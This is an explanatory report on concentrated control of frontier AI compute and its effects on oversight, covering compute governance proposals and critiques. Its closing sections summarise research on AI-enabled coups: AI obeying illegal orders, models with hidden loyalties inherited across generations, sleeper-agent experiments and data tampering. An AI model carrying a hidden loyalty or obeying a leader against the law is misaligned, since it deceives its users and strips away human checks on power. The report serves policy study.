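# Concentrated control over frontier AI training compute: effects on oversight, dissent and institutional resilience

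## Who controls the computing power used to train frontier AI

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. In training, chips process a very large amount of text, images or other data, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) to improve its next outputs slightly. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both use the same kinds of chip, most of which belong to a handful of companies. Frontier training compute is the amount needed to train a model at or near the current limit of capability. A controller is any person or body that can grant, withhold or direct that compute, whether as owner, landlord, manager or government.

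Developers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Compute thresholds, above which legal or treaty duties apply, use the same unit. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose figures underlie much of what outsiders know about AI compute. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

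Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. The H100, a data-centre chip designed by the American company Nvidia, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, training Grok 4 would take about 8,000 years on a single H100 and about a month on 100,000 of them. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster sustains its rated speed.

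The hundred thousand chips have to work together. Each handles part of the model or the data, then exchanges results with the others before the next step, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. Developers therefore want their chips close together, on very fast networks, with enough power to run them all. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that a training cluster can need hundreds of megawatts. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

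To add up fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Google's seventh-generation TPU, its in-house AI chip, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses only rated speeds and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for some work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

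### Four kinds of control

The most obvious way to control computing power is to own the chips. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Renting out data centres is a separate power from using them, because the landlord and the user are then different companies. Amazon owns a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, that it built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At the end of 2025, the campus held computing power equivalent to about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic is a tenant in this arrangement, meaning a developer that trains or runs models on another company's compute. A landlord can also be its tenant's rival, as with SpaceX, which leases its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

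Managers exercise a third kind of control inside a company when they decide which division gets the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, shares the other half with uses such as recommender systems.

Governments restrict compute by law. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, began to review licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

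All four can apply to the same chip at once, and none is complete. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own cloud customers, OpenAI lacks operational control of those chips and cannot switch them to research. A state with a data centre on its soil may be in a similar position. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) points out that a government's claim of jurisdiction does not by itself let it compel access or restrict use; its ability to do so depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

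### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Most of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to SpaceXAI, to Chinese firms and to enterprises that buy their own chips. "Sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the US support, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these projects too.

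Epoch AI infers how many chips each designer has delivered, mostly from reported revenue, then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending to divide them among buyers. Epoch AI (2026) assigns in-house chips to the company that designed them, so it counts every TPU as Google's. One weakness of this method is that the total includes chips that had been sold but not yet installed. Another is that Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, so it counts a data centre that belongs partly to outside investors as the technology company's.

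The estimate has also changed once. Epoch AI first published the share as about two-thirds, up from around 60%. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which had added around 1 million H100e to the world total. Removing 1 million from a total of about 21 million would raise a share of 68% to 71%, so the correction probably explains the difference. Both versions show the share rising over time.

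In figures from late 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 26%, 19% and 16% of world cloud revenue, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026). Services specific to AI make up only about a third of that revenue. The figures suggest that the rental of computing power is about as concentrated as the ownership of chips, though Meta is not in the ranking because it has no cloud division.

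### Who uses them

The ranking of users looks quite different from the ranking of owners, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated the computing power that five American developers use for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Compute in use, Dec 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
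|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

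The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable of the large ones because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and Epoch AI only had to convert that figure into chips. The Anthropic estimate relies largely on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity, an imperfect source because the two companies compete. The wide intervals for Google and Meta reflect uncertainty about how each company divides its chips.

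In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute and that the five developers together had probably less than half. The September medians for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to get from sale to service, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 and the five had 38% of them. If chips take two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to 51%. The May estimate of less than half is therefore likely to be right, but it depends on how fast data centres install the chips they buy.

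Frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute may grow. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI offers an illustration it calls naïve: if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Limits on chip production or funding could end this growth sooner.

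### What goes into training

Neither ranking measures compute used for training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than the final runs that produce released models. If the 2024 pattern held, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and so less than 4% of the world's. On those numbers, the world has many times the chips that a frontier run requires. But few organisations can use enough of them in one connected cluster.

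At the end of May 2026, only five sites on Epoch AI's list of large data centres exceeded 400,000 H100e: Meta's Prometheus, the New Carlisle campus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the Stargate site at Abilene in Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Each had a different owner (Oracle owns Abilene). Among the five developers in the table, Meta and SpaceXAI used one site each, and Anthropic and OpenAI used two each, with Anthropic and SpaceXAI sharing Colossus 2. The list covers a minority of the world's chips, and counting large sites can miss developers that are able to train frontier models. Google, the largest owner of all, had no site on the list above 400,000 H100e because its capacity is spread across more than a dozen smaller campuses, but it can still train a frontier model.

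How concentrated compute is depends on whether one measures ownership, use or the capacity for frontier training. Ownership is highly concentrated among five hyperscalers, and becoming more so. Use is more dispersed, and much of it is unrelated to frontier AI. The capacity for frontier training probably lies with a group about as small as the owners, but with different members. It includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute from others, but apparently not Oracle, which rents its compute to others.

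### Countries and the chip supply chain

AI compute is distributed even more unevenly between countries. Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to customs-based estimates summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Estimates for China depend on what is counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled stock at 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates 2.8 million H100e (1.8 to 4.8 million), around 14% of the total. American export controls generally permit such renting, so restricting where chips are sent leaves much of their use unrestricted.

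China's share of AI computing looks larger when measured by facilities than by chips. An Oxford University study reported by GZERO Media found that American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. That gives China nearly 30% of the hubs, but hubs vary widely in capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable systems.

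The companies that own AI computing power depend on a few suppliers. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100 chips, about two-thirds of the world total. Google's TPUs made up most of the rest, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei accounted for the remainder. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips but do not make them, and all four rely on a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. China's alternative is small so far, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

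### What nobody outside the companies knows

The most important gap is that the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026 is unknown. Epoch AI has had limited data since early 2025 on closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would give about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for mid-2026, but this is a projection, not a measurement.

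The usage estimates omit Chinese developers, and Epoch AI does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give to their own frontier models. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and the industry has grown quickly since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces TPUs with Google, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, more than OpenAI's entire estimated compute at the end of 2025. Broadcom also plans to sell TPUs directly to Anthropic, which would then own chips it now rents, so it would no longer be accurate to count every TPU as Google's.

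### Oversight, dissent, compliance and resilience

Oversight is the ability of someone other than the decision-maker to see a decision, challenge it and have it changed or stopped. Concentrated compute might make oversight easier, because inspectors have fewer places to visit, or harder, because it is difficult to refuse whoever controls compute that others can't get elsewhere.

Dissent is disagreement that staff or outsiders act on. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between objecting from within, which he called voice, and leaving, which he called exit. Outsiders can also dissent by withholding something the controller needs. Dissent is effective when it changes the decision, which is much harder to achieve than the freedom to complain.

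Compliance means keeping safety commitments and obeying the law. Almost any company can comply when it has little to lose by doing so, so the test is whether it still complies when that means losing revenue or a lead over competitors.

Resilience is the ability of governance arrangements to keep working through a shock, such as a serious accident, a change of ownership or government, or an interruption in the supply of chips. Shared dependence is a particular worry because it can lead to common-cause failure, in which apparently separate bodies fail together. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but by spring 2026 both had contracts for compute with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so trouble at any one of those providers could affect both.

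Concentrated control of compute is responsible for an effect on oversight, dissent or institutional resilience only if the effect would be weaker with the same chips spread among more organizations. A company that ends a developer's lease on chips is using its control of compute directly. A company that dismisses a researcher for objecting is using its power as an employer, which it would have whether it owned its chips or rented them. Compute matters in the researcher's case only indirectly, to the extent that few other places the researcher could work have a cluster of the same size.

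## The case that a few controllers make oversight possible

Compute governance means using rules about chips to govern the AI systems that run on them. Its supporters argue that a regulator can oversee frontier AI because training takes so much hardware and so few companies make or hold that hardware. The regulator could watch ten companies with very large data centres, even though it could never watch every programmer with a laptop. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument in detail. Its nineteen authors worked at universities, research institutes and OpenAI, and disagreed about which of the policies they described were desirable.

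### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other things needed to train a model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They say this is because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Chips are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one company's job can't do another's. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit what a state may do to the people who have it.

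Large training clusters are easier to monitor because they are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and a building that uses that much power needs permits, a grid connection and a cooling plant that satellites can photograph. Officials can therefore list the organisations able to train a frontier model before any of them starts. But they can't tell from the list what the chips are doing, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or hosting websites.

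Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A government can therefore allocate compute by lending it to university researchers or withholding it from a hostile state, and a cloud company can enforce its rules by cutting off customers who break them. Nobody can cut off access to a trained model once its parameters are public or stolen, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. For that reason, Sastry and colleagues want rules on development as well as on use.

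Because compute is quantifiable, a regulator can set a numerical threshold. It can also check a report against the developer's hardware by counting the chips, looking up their speed and working out the largest training run that the cluster could have completed in a given time.

The chip supply chain is concentrated at TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Regulators could therefore track chips from the factory onwards, and a country or company that lost access would struggle to find another source. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a basic registry could run on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

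Only the last of these properties depends on having few controllers. If a thousand firms each owned one large cluster, the clusters would still be visible, countable and easy to switch off. Having few owners mainly reduces a regulator's work. Belfield, who was also one of the nineteen authors, expects five to ten companies to matter, each starting a frontier run once or twice a year. A regulator could closely examine each of the resulting 5 to 20 runs a year.

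### A compute-based regime, step by step

The first step is to set a threshold above which developers have extra duties. Regulators would prefer to base these duties on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use the amount of training compute as a proxy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequence data, because a small specialised model might help someone design a biological weapon. Nearly all of the industry falls below the threshold and has no extra duties.

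Reports come next, ideally from two sources. The developer notifies the government that it plans a run above the threshold. Separately, the cloud provider carries out a "know your customer" check, borrowed from banking, to establish who is renting the chips, and reports very large jobs. Sastry and colleagues point out that providers already have most of the information they would need. They bill by the chip-hour, and they know which types of chip a customer has rented and how the network connects them. Traffic patterns also offer clues, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. The provider doesn't need to look at the customer's data or code for any of this.

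A developer that rents its compute would then need the owner's help to hide a training run. This improves oversight, but only if the developer and the owner are different companies. A regulator could compare two sets of records for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. More concentrated control makes oversight worse in the case of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, because both sets would come from the same corporate group.

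The developer would then submit a risk assessment, which Belfield envisions as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write them. A safety case for a training run would cover the capabilities the developer expects, protection against theft and plans for testing, and outside assessors would review it. Belfield thinks notification could eventually become pre-approval, so a run could not start until the regulator was satisfied. Independent testers would examine the model during training and again before release.

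Inspectors check whether the reports are true. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be working on an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, not what it is working on. Inspectors would also visit sites to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

If a developer breaks the rules, the regulator halts the training run and can penalise both the developer and the data centre. Its strongest sanction is to stop the company from accumulating more chips. Chips soon go out of date, so a company can't protect itself for long by stockpiling them. Sastry and colleagues would have cloud providers carry out suspensions but leave the decision to the regulator, because providers profit from granting access. They also discuss chips that would stop working without a regularly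 renewed digital licence, though they call such mechanisms highly speculative.

### What a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP catches

The H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. If a training run achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, each chip completes roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 chips.

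| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 | 0.03% |
| Threshold in the 2023 order | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 0.8% |
| Frontier in mid-2026 (projection) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 800,000 | 4% |

The last column uses an assumed stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly Epoch AI's corrected total. Training at 8-bit precision could halve the number of chips needed.

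Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough compute for a run at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would cost at least $100 million, but they calculated the cost of a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run at the threshold would cost about $520 million. They are right that no university lab or ordinary start-up could pay for that.

But the world's chips would be enough for about 600 such runs at once. The 29% not owned by the five hyperscalers would be enough for about 180, and the chips that Epoch AI believes have been smuggled into China would be enough for about 20. These are upper limits, because many of the chips are in small or poorly connected clusters and most are busy with other work. Even so, a shortage of chips no longer limits runs of this size to a handful of organisations. No developer had publicly reached the executive order's threshold when it was set, but less than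 two years later Grok 4 was trained with five times that much compute.

The claim holds up much better at the frontier. A run on the scale projected for mid-2026 would occupy 800,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 400,000 at 8-bit precision, and only five sites on Epoch AI's list were larger than 400,000. A regulator that wants to deal with only a few companies therefore has to keep raising its threshold. Belfield expects it to do so, and Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, so the rules would stop covering models as capable as earlier frontier ones. The argument that small numbers make oversight possible is strongest for dangers that appear first in the largest models and that society can prepare for before smaller models catch up.

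A large training run could avoid two of the 2023 order's reporting rules. Owners had to report a cluster if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, but 32,000 H100s reach only a third of that at their 16-bit rating. The check on foreign cloud customers applied only to models trained in a data centre that was itself reportable. A foreign developer could therefore have rented 32,000 H100s in a data centre below the threshold and trained past 10²⁶ FLOP in three months without triggering either rule. The developer's own duty to notify might still have applied, but it relies on the company's honesty.

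Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch the diversion of chips, because a frontier cluster needs so many chips. If someone diverted 32,000 chips from a registry of 20 million, checking about 1,900 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The registry would have to be complete, though, and chips already smuggled would not be in it.

### Taking the regime abroad

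A country that regulates alone may push training elsewhere, so domestic regulation is only the first of four institutions that Belfield proposes. He would add an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to set common standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is intangible software. Belfield agrees that a trained model is intangible, but replies that training takes costly equipment and a great deal of power.

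His third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency leverage. Members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. Only a few governments would need to participate actively, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield says that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees have 6 to 59 manufacturers each.

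Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training at highly secure sites. He thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by technology companies or single states. It would also change the regulator's job, because governments in the partnership would help run the main project they were meant to supervise, whereas the other three institutions oversee competing companies.

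An international agency might also need a way to monitor computation without relying on its member governments. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre proposes that hardware report its computation both to the company responsible for it and directly to the agency. A government that wanted to conceal a domestic project would then have to defeat the hardware's reporting as well as pressure the company.

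The most far-reaching plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers think AI development on its present course is likely to end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban most training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet, and they propose reaching it in stages.

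The draft would deliberately concentrate chips in fewer places, partly because such sites are easier to watch and partly because other countries could disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) into declared sites open to inspection. It would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. One suggestion is that the US government could use its power to take private property in return for compensation.

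The limit of 16 H100s fits the training thresholds because someone with a small undeclared cluster could not realistically complete a banned run, unless distributed training let them combine many such clusters. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, which assumes that the chips run at full rated speed. At 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴.

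Better algorithms make compute controls less effective by reducing the number of chips needed to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 16 in about seven years, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. The draft therefore restricts research as well, and countries would verify this partly through interviews with researchers and programmes for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Compute governance was attractive partly because it regulates hardware and leaves people alone, but its strictest version can't avoid regulating people for long.

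### What the supporters concede

Some dangerous systems can be trained or modified with so little compute that compute rules would not cover them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one processor and $200.

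They take the risk of abuse just as seriously. Central control over compute could help a government suppress dissent or entrench inequality, and powerful companies might capture the regulator and turn it against their rivals. A database of who is training what would attract spies, and hackers might take over a mechanism for switching off chips remotely. One safeguard they discuss is requiring several parties to approve a large training run, as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to unlock them. That would stop one reckless actor, but it would give every signatory a veto over the technology.

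The safeguards Sastry and colleagues propose are mostly limits on scope. They say regulators should leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, collect as little private information as possible, and impose controls in advance only where the harm would be too great to put right afterwards. The other safeguards are procedural, and would be written into law where possible. They include public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors general, public reports and review by the courts. These procedures would let people outside the regulator see and challenge its decisions. But they depend on courts and officials that can resist the government, so they offer the least protection in the countries where abuse is most likely.

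Safeguards are weaker at the international level. Belfield admits that critics could see the Secure Chips Agreement as another Non-Proliferation Treaty, with one group of states deciding what the rest may have. He also thinks his agency would probably begin without China. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, while other countries could join the council's debates only by invitation. This would give the two powers strong oversight of each other but leave other countries with little oversight of either.

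Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They mainly reply that the current course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

Barnett and Scher, who co-wrote the draft, had been more cautious six months earlier. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rated the danger of a bad "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium under an international halt, medium in a lightly regulated world similar to today's, and high under an American national project. On those ratings, a halt is better than the present course because it lowers the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, but it has no clear advantage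 in preventing tyranny.

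## The case that concentration removes the checks on those in control

A regulator can inspect ten companies more easily than a thousand, but with only ten, fewer outsiders can tell when something is wrong. Critics of concentration think this loss matters more than easier inspection. They worry less about a rogue developer hiding a training run than about the people in charge of the largest projects becoming answerable to nobody.

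Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies how society might handle very advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. In it, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if the West merged its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and the allied partnership that Belfield proposes could eventually absorb the private developers and get priority access to the most advanced chips. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", in exchange for possible gains in safety, security and legitimacy.

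### One project or several

Engineers at competing developers understand frontier models well enough to spot a rival's malpractice, and their employers benefit if they expose it. If the developers merged into one project, most people with that expertise would work for the project they might need to criticise. The project would also have less reason to prove that its models serve users rather than the project itself, because users would have no alternative.

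People outside the project would probably get less access to advanced AI. A monopoly can keep its best systems for itself because it has no competitors forcing it to sell good products soon and cheaply. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking of systems far more useful than a chatbot, so a public without access to such systems would have much less power relative to the project.

The project would also become more closely tied to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

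These effects depend on compute to different degrees. If one body received all the frontier chips, outside experts would have no comparable models of their own, and customers would have no other supplier. Concentrated compute would lead to closer ties to government only if the government controlled the chips or focused its attention on whoever did.

Hadshar and Davidson grant that a merger would have advantages. Western companies would stop racing each other, although teams inside the project might still compete. Security staff would have fewer networks to defend, probably with the government's help. Pooling chips would speed up the work. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as OpenAI alone. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so if the project devoted the same share of its chips to training, the merger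 would equal about nine months of growth. A longer lead over China could give the United States time to slow down when the systems became dangerous.

A single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by centralising its own efforts, trying harder to steal the models or blockading Taiwan. American politicians might also find it hard to pause a project they had justified as a way to beat China.

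Hadshar and Davidson call their paper a rough research note. They say it's very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if only a central project could prevent its models from being stolen, if regulation could not restrain racing between companies, or if China lacked the chips to speed up much. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher.

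A well-designed project might avoid some of the dangers. It could train the base models and let many companies adapt and sell them. The law could limit its lobbying and media investments and require it to disclose its capabilities. But a company in a competitive market shares its products because it would otherwise go out of business, whereas a monopoly would share them only because a policy required it to. Hadshar and Davidson haven't found a convincing account of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring that policy.

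They don't think a merger is inevitable either. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if revenue is more than double the cost of training, two developers can split the market and both survive. Requiring a leader to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, where effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would be one way to stop it from pulling too far ahead. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the rivals would be about ten months behind.

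### Replacing the people a coup needs

Davidson and Hadshar later examined the worst case with Lukas Finnveden in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a state today needs other people's cooperation. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, but those soldiers still had to obey. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for this cooperation once it surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which would take systems far more capable than those of 2025.

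One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. Suppose a military replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Civil servants are a similar check, and a president could also replace them with obedient AI.

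This danger would remain even if the same chips were spread among many more companies. A president could demand obedient robots from ten suppliers as easily as from one, and would have a better chance of finding one that agreed. A rule about who commands military AI would help, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Another danger is AI with a hidden loyalty, which would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next, and the military could eventually buy a model compromised by tampering done years earlier.

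People who own no chips might also be able to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, include foreign states, company insiders and terrorist groups among those who might do so, chiefly through its training data. They judge that current models aren't yet capable enough to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, though simpler kinds of tampering already work.

Having more developers would do little to prevent hidden loyalties in AI models, but it could make them easier to find. A rival with equally good models could help audit a suspect model, and a government could use one developer's systems to monitor another's. If one project were far ahead, outside auditors would have weaker tools, and the project's own audits might rely on models that shared the hidden loyalty.

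Exclusive access to the strongest AI depends on compute much more directly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. Chips also determine how many copies of a model can run at once. They think one company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, if each were as efficient as a human brain. A company with twice as many chips could run twice as many copies of the same model, and so have twice the workforce.

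Access could become just as unequal within a company. Executives might exempt themselves from limits on dangerous capabilities, and those who allocate chips could give more to their own projects. They could do this however many companies there were, but they would gain less if rivals had similar systems.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expected the number of frontier projects to shrink, but some later evidence suggests otherwise. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. That counts against a long lead based on compute, but it isn't decisive. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, so a company may be further ahead than its best released model suggests.

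*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentration alone doesn't show that catastrophe will follow, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer an explanation, but they support it mostly with invented scenarios and with experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to hide their aims. There is no known case of a coup of the kind they describe.

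### Fewer people who must agree, and fewer who can report

Frontier developers still need a large research staff, which limits what their leaders can do. Leaders can dismiss one researcher who objects, but they can't dismiss all their researchers and still train a model. Any researcher could also tell a regulator or a journalist what they have seen. If AI did the research, leaders would need far fewer people to agree, and far fewer people would know enough to report anything.

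Serious wrongdoing is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 95% with 300 people and 5% with five. Real employees influence each other and fear the same employer, so the chance with 300 would be lower than 95%, but they would still be much harder to keep quiet than five.

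Companies may replace staff with AI because it is cheaper and faster, without anyone planning a coup. A company that kept people in every decision could fall behind one that didn't. Spreading the chips among more owners would not remove that competitive pressure and might increase it. But concentrated compute makes the consequences worse. Once AI does the work, a manager can expand a project by giving it more chips instead of persuading more researchers to join, so power that staff now hold would pass to whoever allocates the compute.

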